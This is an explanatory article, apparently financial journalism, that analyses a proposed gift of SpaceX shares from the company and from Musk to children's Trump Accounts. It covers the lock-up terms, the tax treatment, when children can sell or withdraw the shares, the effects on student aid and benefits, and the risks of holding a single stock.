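Shareholders are paying for a second gift modeled on Musk's pledge, not for the pledge itself, because he still promises a share of his own for each one the company gives. Their complaint is still reasonable. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives who give away a company's money are spending other people's money, and that shareholders who like a cause can support it themselves. Shotwell is doing that with her own stock. Musk could have given every child two shares from his own holdings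 and hardly noticed the difference.

The complaint is stronger because shareholders pay in December, six months before Musk does. If he changed his mind in the meantime, most children would receive only the shares that SpaceX's owners had helped to fund.

It is unclear what the company gets for the money. In its release, SpaceX cited the benefit to children, saying that ownership should extend to young Americans "for their long-term benefit". Lin quotes Christopher Brankin, a markets adviser at the brokerage Mitrade, who expects the giveaway to create a "client pipeline for trading platforms", which would help brokers more than SpaceX.

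A better argument is goodwill. SpaceX depends on the federal government for contracts, launch licenses and permission to use radio frequencies, and politicians may be friendlier to a company with tens of millions of young shareholders. Their parents might also choose Starlink. The Treasury counts about 44 million families with children, so SpaceX's part of the cost is about $200 a family, which is expensive for advertising. The total is more than Starlink earned in 2025, even by a measure that leaves out many costs.

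On the other hand, the gift pays for itself if it raises SpaceX's value by 0.5%. That might happen, but nobody could prove that the gift was the cause. Small shareholders who already trust Musk with 82% of the votes will probably accept the argument. Any who don't can sell their shares, though they will have lost 65 cents on each.

### Musk's lock-up and its exceptions

None of this applies to Musk's share, because it already exists. What holds it up is his lock-up, which is much stricter than most.

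Founders and early investors usually agree to wait 180 days after an IPO. SpaceX used several timetables:

| Who | Length | Early releases | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, for issuing new stock | 180 days | None, but with exceptions for employees and acquisitions | 8 December 2026 |
| Most earlier shareholders | 180 days | In stages from August | 8 December 2026 |
| Some large shareholders, for part of their stock | More than a year | In stages from early 2027 | After second-quarter results in 2027 |
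| Musk | 366 days | None | 12 June 2027 |

Avery Marquez of the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital told Gerut that the lock-up was one of the most complicated the firm had ever seen. By 8 December most of the earlier shareholders could already sell a large part of their stock, while the lock-up on Musk's shares ends all at once.

The June date in the final prospectus, which Inside the Suits checked, is a Saturday, so the first business day on which Musk would be free to give the shares is Monday 14 June.

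The lock-up is looser for gifts than Musk's posts suggest. The prospectus allows genuine gifts and charitable contributions during the period, as long as the giver gets nothing of value in return and the recipient signs a lock-up for the time remaining. Goldman Sachs can also consent to a transfer. Musk could probably have given the shares to a charity in December, and the charity could have held them until June. The charity might even have passed them to the accounts if the same agreement was signed by the trustee, who generally can't sell donated stock for years anyway.

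One possible reason for waiting is publicity. A donor who uses the exception must not announce the gift voluntarily, and a gift to every child in America is hard to keep quiet. Waiting also avoids the paperwork and lets Musk keep the shares for another six months. The only explanation he has given is that his shares are locked up.

### What the Form 4 will report

Since 2023, the SEC has required executives and directors to report a gift of their company's stock within two business days. Before that, they could usually wait until after the end of the year. If Musk gives the shares on Monday 14 June, he must report the gift by the end of Wednesday 16 June.

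Musk will have to report the date, the number and class of the shares, and how many he has left. If the form lists 70 million Class A shares, he has matched a gift to nearly every account. If it lists 10 million, then evidently either SpaceX gave only to claimed accounts or he is giving in batches.

Musk has to file a Form 4 when the stock leaves him, before a charity and the Treasury have handled it, so the filing won't show whether any child has received a share. If the charity is his own foundation, it could hold the shares for some time. Shotwell is also an officer and director, so her December gift requires a Form 4 and should give outsiders an early example of the reporting.

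### Musk's taxes

Musk will owe no capital gains tax on shares he gives away, because the tax applies when an owner sells at a profit. Founders usually pay very little for their shares, so nearly the whole sale price would be taxable gain. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, he would owe as much as $2.1 billion if he sold 70 million shares at $127.44.

The avoided capital gains tax overstates what Musk saves, since he probably wouldn't have sold the shares. Gerut writes that Musk has kept his Tesla stock and borrowed against it, selling only as a last resort. His real sacrifice is the Class A shares, which he can pledge for loans without giving up votes, whereas pledging a Class B share generally converts it to Class A. He has about 850 million Class A shares, and the gift would use about 8% of them.

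Gift tax is a separate federal tax that the giver pays. In 2026 a donor can give each person $19,000 without owing it or using up any of a $15 million lifetime exemption. A share worth $127 is obviously below the limit, but Rios explains that the $19,000 exclusion covers only gifts the recipient can use right away. A child can't use money in a Trump Account for years. If Musk gave directly to the accounts and the exclusion didn't apply, the 40% tax could be enormous:

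($8.92 billion − $15 million) × 40% ≈ $3.6 billion

The IRS dealt with this problem for ordinary donors in June, just before the accounts opened. Its safe harbor, Revenue Procedure 2026-25, treats qualifying contributions by individuals as gifts that a child can use immediately (Cohn, *IRS offers safe harbor for Trump accounts*, 29 June 2026). A grandparent who adds $500 therefore generally doesn't need to worry about gift tax. Rios doubted that a gift on Musk's scale would qualify.

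Musk probably won't need the safe harbor. The September regulations require donated stock to come from a government or a charity, and gifts to a qualifying charity are free of gift tax in any amount. The safe harbor would matter only if the Treasury changed the rules to let individuals contribute stock. If Musk gave shares to children outside the Trump Account system, for example in custodial accounts, the $19,000 exclusion would already cover the gifts.

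The charity route should also give Musk an income tax deduction, which he could not claim for a gift made directly to children. For listed stock that he has owned for more than a year, the deduction is generally the full market value. The yearly limit depends on the kind of charity:

| Recipient | Most he can deduct in a year | Income he would need over six years to deduct $8.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
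| Public charity, including a donor-advised fund | 30% of income | About $30 billion |
| Most private foundations | 20% of income | About $45 billion |

Musk can claim the deduction in 2027 and carry unused amounts forward for five more years. Since 2026 the deduction has saved top-rate taxpayers at most 35 cents per dollar deducted, so deducting his half of the gift in full would reduce his taxes by about $3.1 billion. Other taxpayers would in effect pay for about a third of his half.

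A full deduction requires a lot of taxable income, and someone who lives on loans may have little. Musk's income jumps when he exercises stock options. In 2021 he exercised a large batch of Tesla options, faced a tax bill of around $11 billion and gave about 5 million Tesla shares, worth $5.7 billion, to charity. He now has 350 million SpaceX options. If he exercises them in 2027 or soon after, the deduction could be very valuable. Otherwise, he may bear nearly the whole cost of his shares.

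## What a child will own and when it can be spent

Nobody can spend the money from a donated SpaceX share before the year the child turns 18, which is 2044 for a baby born in 2026. The child will then generally owe income tax on everything withdrawn, not only on the gain. At ordinary stock-market returns, a share worth $130 today would be worth a few hundred dollars by 2044.

### When three children could sell and spend

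If the company share arrives in mid-December 2026 and Musk's share in mid-June 2027, the dates for three children would be:

| Child | Company share can be sold from | Musk's share can be sold from | First withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby born in August 2026 | Mid-December 2031 | Mid-June 2032 | 1 January 2044 |
| Ten-year-old born in May 2016 | Mid-December 2031 | Mid-June 2032 | 1 January 2034 |
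| Sixteen-year-old born in March 2010 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

The example uses a baby born in August because a younger one might miss the December share. The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025) describes a plan to pay out gifts to a class of children once a quarter, to those who were in the class when the quarter began. If the Treasury still follows that plan, a December delivery would go to children who had accounts on 1 October.

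The ban on selling the baby's share ends twelve years before the first withdrawal. If the trustee sells the share during that period, the money has to go into an index fund. For the ten-year-old, the period lasts about two years, from age 15 to 17.

It is less clear whether the trustee would have to sell. Almazora and Lin report when the ban ends and mention no duty to sell afterwards. The Treasury's argument that a donated share uses no account funds also suggests that the share could stay in the account. But the IRS was considering a rule that would make trustees sell any fund that stopped qualifying as an eligible investment. If the IRS treated donated stock the same way, trustees might have to sell around 50 million SpaceX shares in December 2031, assuming that every opened account had received one.

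A parent can't get rid of the share sooner by changing trustees, because a transfer during the growth period must include the entire balance.

The sixteen-year-old has the simplest timetable. Her growth period and the ban on selling both end on 31 December 2027. From the next day she can keep the share, sell it and buy something else inside the account, or take the money out. She will have waited a little over a year for the company share and about six months for Musk's.

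She may still need a parent's help, since she will be 17 until March. The U.S. government's website for the accounts describes the parent as the child's "sole custodian until they turn 18". The IRS notice leaves the age of majority to state law, which sets it at 19 in Alabama and Nebraska and 21 in Mississippi.

None of the three has to sell at 18. The account continues under traditional IRA rules, or the trustee may automatically move everything into an ordinary traditional IRA if the account's terms allow it. Under current law, the sixteen-year-old could leave her share there until 2085, the year she turns 75.

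### Tax on a withdrawal

Donated stock appears to be fully taxable when withdrawn. Owners of a traditional IRA pay ordinary income tax on withdrawals, except on the part that comes from basis, which is money that has already been taxed. Parents' contributions to a Trump Account create basis, but according to the IRS, a charity's gift to a class of children does not. The IRS notice came out before the Treasury accepted stock, but the same treatment should apply because donated shares enter the accounts as the same kind of gift.

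A child therefore owes tax even if the share has lost value. If the share is worth $130 when she receives it and $100 when she withdraws it, her taxable income goes up by $100.

Families who have added their own money can't choose to withdraw that part first. If a grandmother has contributed $500 and the whole account is worth $2,000, a quarter of any withdrawal is tax-free, whichever investment the trustee sells to pay for it. If the child sells a SpaceX share for $130 and withdraws the cash, $32.50 is tax-free and the other $97.50 is taxable.

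Withdrawals before age 59½ usually incur an extra charge of 10% of the taxable amount. The exceptions that matter most to young adults are for college costs and for a first home, up to a lifetime limit of $10,000. Others cover disability, large medical bills and the birth or adoption of a child. Income tax still applies even when an exception removes the 10% charge.

One exception allows up to $1,000 a year for a personal or family emergency, but only from the part of the balance above $1,000, so it would often not help a poor family. An account that holds only two SpaceX shares would have to quadruple in value before its owner could use the exception. Emergency withdrawals are also unavailable during the growth period, because the IRS notice forbids hardship withdrawals then.

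Many 18-year-olds would owe no income tax on such a small amount. A dependent student with $5,000 from a summer job could withdraw $130 in 2026 terms and stay below the standard deduction. She would owe the 10% charge of $13 unless she spent the money on college costs. A worker in the 12% tax bracket would owe $28.60 on the same $130.

An owner with low income at 18 can also benefit from converting the account to a Roth IRA after the growth period. The owner pays tax on the balance at conversion in exchange for tax-free withdrawals in retirement. A student whose tax rate is zero could convert a few hundred dollars without owing any tax.

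A child who sells one share at 18 would do a little better holding it in an ordinary brokerage account than in a Trump Account. Rios explains that someone who receives stock as a gift also takes over the donor's original cost, so nearly the whole sale price of one of Musk's shares would be taxable in either account. But in the ordinary account, the child would pay capital gains rates, which are 0% for people with low incomes, and would not face the 10% charge. The Trump Account becomes as good if the owner keeps trading inside it for decades, because sales within an IRA are not taxable.

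### Votes and dividends

A Class A share carries a vote, but it isn't clear who will cast it. The trustee legally holds the shares. With an ordinary brokerage IRA, the firm normally sends the ballot to the owner and votes as instructed. For a child's account, the instructions would come from the parent. The IRS's list of powers for the "responsible party" who manages a child's account includes choosing index funds and requesting transfers, but not voting. Perhaps that is because index funds vote on behalf of their investors, so the question didn't come up until the accounts could hold stock.

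Who votes the children's shares matters less at SpaceX than it would at another company, because even if one trustee cast the votes of 70 million children as a block, that trustee would hold only about 0.1% of the total.

Dividends belong to the account, but SpaceX doesn't expect to pay any. If it did, the cash would have to stay in the account during the growth period, and the trustee would have to invest it promptly. Trustees must disclose where dividends go when the family gives no instructions, according to *IRS Issues Pair of Proposed Trump Account Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Stinson. Any SpaceX dividends would presumably go into an index fund, since the trustee couldn't use them to buy more SpaceX stock.

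### Student aid and public benefits

The account probably won't reduce a student's federal aid while the money stays in it, because the aid formula excludes the value of retirement accounts and a Trump Account is legally one. If the government did count it as the student's asset, the formula would treat 20% of its value as available for college costs, or about $52 a year for two shares.

The taxable part of a withdrawal counts as the student's income on a financial aid application two years later. But the aid formula excludes roughly the first $11,000 of a dependent student's income, so a few hundred dollars would rarely affect the student's aid.

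An account is also fairly unlikely to affect a poor family's eligibility for most benefits. Food stamp rules don't count retirement accounts, and Medicaid rules for most children and parents don't count savings. Rules for cash assistance vary by state.

The main danger is to young people with disabilities who receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit that generally requires a person to own less than $2,000 in countable assets. A Trump Account probably doesn't count toward that limit during the growth period, when nobody can withdraw from it, but it may well count afterward, when the owner can. Two shares alone would not exceed the limit, but two shares plus a $1,000 federal deposit with 17 years of growth might.

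Congress lets families move a Trump Account into an ABLE account, which allows people with disabilities to save without losing benefits. The first $100,000 in an ABLE account does not count toward SSI's asset limit. A family can make the transfer only during the calendar year in which the child turns 17, and must transfer the entire balance.

Donated stock could block a transfer to an ABLE account. ABLE accounts generally take cash, so the trustee would have to sell the SpaceX share before the transfer. The sixteen-year-old turns 17 in 2027, and the ban on selling her share ends on the last day of that year, when her chance to move the account also expires. Unless the Treasury allows an early sale for the transfer, a gift of about $130 could prevent her from protecting everything else in her account. The ten-year-old would not have this problem with his first two shares, since he turns 17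 after the five years are over. Yearly gifts from Musk would recreate the problem, because the boy would always hold some shares donated less than five years earlier.

### What $130 becomes

The value after *n* years at a steady annual return *r* is:

value = $130 × (1 + *r*)ⁿ

The table uses 5 years for a child born in 2014 and 18 years for the baby. The after-tax columns assume that the owner withdraws everything and pays 12% income tax plus the 10% charge, leaving 78%.

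| Annual return | After 5 years | After tax | After 18 years | After tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | $101 | $78 | $52 | $40 |
| 4% | $158 | $123 | $263 | $205 |
| 7% | $182 | $142 | $439 | $343 |
| 10% | $209 | $163 | $723 | $564 |
| 15% | $261 | $204 | $1,609 | $1,255 |

If the owner spends the money on college, the 10% charge doesn't apply, and $387 of the $439 is left after tax. For the baby, inflation matters more than tax. At 2.5% a year, $439 in 2044 would buy about what $282 buys now.

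Long-run returns on the S&P 500 have averaged about 10% a year before inflation. An example on the U.S. government's website, based on the index's historical averages, has $1,000 at birth growing to $15,000 without further contributions. At 10% a year that would take about 28 years, a decade past the child's eighteenth birthday.

The 15% row shows how hard it would be for SpaceX to make these children rich. At that annual return, one $130 share would be worth about $1,600 after 18 years. SpaceX is already worth about $1.8 trillion at $130 a share, and it would have to be worth about $22 trillion by then, even if it never issued another share. Someone who shares Musk's optimism about the future economy may find that plausible.

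### The risk of a single stock

A steady 7% or 10% return is a reasonable illustration for an index fund, but single stocks rarely behave like that. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied nearly 26,000 common stocks that traded on the main US exchanges between 1926 and 2016. He calculated what an investor would have earned by holding each stock for its whole life in the data, with dividends reinvested, and compared that with the return on one-month Treasury bills, which are about as safe as an investment gets.

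Only 42.6% of the stocks beat the Treasury bills. The median stock lost about 2% over its lifetime, and the most common outcome was a loss of nearly everything. Yet the market as a whole did very well, because a few companies made enormous gains. The best 4% accounted for all the wealth the stock market created beyond what Treasury bills would have paid.

Most stocks can do badly even when the market does well, because a few big winners can lift the total. Suppose ten stocks cost $100 each, then nine fall to $50 and one rises to $2,000. The ten are now worth $2,450, so $100 spread equally across them has become $245, while $100 in any one of the nine has become $50. An index fund always owns the winner, but a child who holds only one company's stock gets that gain only if the company is the winner.

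SpaceX differs from many of the companies in Bessembinder's data, which were small and lasted only a few years. Large companies' stocks beat Treasury bills more often than small companies' stocks did, and SpaceX is unlikely to disappear by 2031. But its size also makes it less likely to produce the kind of huge gains that raised the average, since most of the companies with those gains started out far smaller.

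SpaceX is also newly listed, and newly listed companies have a poor record. Jay Ritter's *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991) followed 1,526 companies that went public from 1975 to 1984. Measured from the closing price on their first day of trading, they returned an average of 34% over three years, compared with 62% for similar companies that were already listed.

Ritter and Tim Loughran later studied a larger group of 4,753 companies that went public between 1970 and 1990, tracking each for five years after its listing. *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995) reports that these companies returned an average of about 5% a year, against 12% for listed companies of the same size. At those rates, $130 would grow over five years to $166 in the new companies and $229 in the others.

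These averages probably overstate the risk for SpaceX. In Ritter's 1991 study, the worst results came from young companies, and SpaceX was 24 years old with billions in revenue when it listed. Its stock had also fallen 21% from its first close by 25 November, so some of the usual underperformance may have happened before the children get their shares. But a price of about 93 times the previous year's revenue is a reason to worry about further underperformance.

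What matters to a family is how much of the child's account depends on this one company. The three children could look very different, with two shares worth $260 in each account:

| Child | Other money in the account | SpaceX's part of the account | Loss if SpaceX halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | $1,000 federal deposit | 21% | 10% |
| Ten-year-old | $250 from the Dells | 51% | 25% |
| Sixteen-year-old | None | 100% | 50% |

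The index-fund rule gives babies fairly good protection but doesn't protect teenagers. Parents can't sell the stock to spread the risk, but they can add money to an index fund alongside it. Almazora warns that such a fund offers less protection when it is weighted towards the stock's industry. The big US indexes are weighted heavily towards technology companies, so a slump in AI stocks could lower the value of both the fund and the stock.

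Nobody has to pay anything in, so a family that gets $130 of stock and loses all of it is no worse off than before the gift. The fair comparison is with a gift of $130 in an index fund, which would be better for a child.

### Ownership as a lesson, and its limits

Musk and the Treasury both argue that a share gives its owner an interest in how business works. An experiment in Israel provides some good evidence for the general idea. Economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave adults stocks and paid them to trade for four to seven weeks, without teaching them anything. Their paper, *Trading Stocks Builds Financial Confidence and Compresses the Gender Gap*, reports that participants then knew more about finance and were more likely to invest, with especially strong effects among women.

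The participants learned by making decisions, but a child with a SpaceX share can't make any for years. Adam Michel's complaint about the lack of choice concerned families' finances, but it applies equally to their education. A family could still talk about a share in an app when the price moves or SpaceX launches a rocket. The trustee will also send the family yearly statements, which can name the charity behind the gift if the charity asks. How much a ten-year-old would learn from this surely depends on whether an adult explains it, which will be easier for adults who already own stocks.

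A small account may have benefits unrelated to investing. In the SEED for Oklahoma Kids experiment, Jin Huang and colleagues (2014) found that mothers reported slightly better social and emotional development in four-year-olds with an account, mainly in disadvantaged families. The likely explanation is that parents became more hopeful about their child's future. But those accounts held $1,000 labeled for college, which is a bigger and clearer signal than one or two SpaceX shares.

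The objection that the gift changes little for a poor family is hard to rebut when the gift is only two shares. At 7% a year, they would be worth about $880 when the baby is 18, or roughly $560 in today's money, which is less than a twentieth of one year's in-state tuition at a typical public university. A family short of rent in 2029 can't withdraw the money, and a better-off family can add up to $5,000 a year to its own child's account.

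The baby would have much more if Musk kept his promise to give a share every year. If he gave one annually from 2028 until her growth period ended, she would have 18 shares in all. If the price rose 7% a year, they would be worth about $7,900 at the end of 2044, or around $5,100 in today's money. That could cover several months of rent or a good part of a year's tuition.
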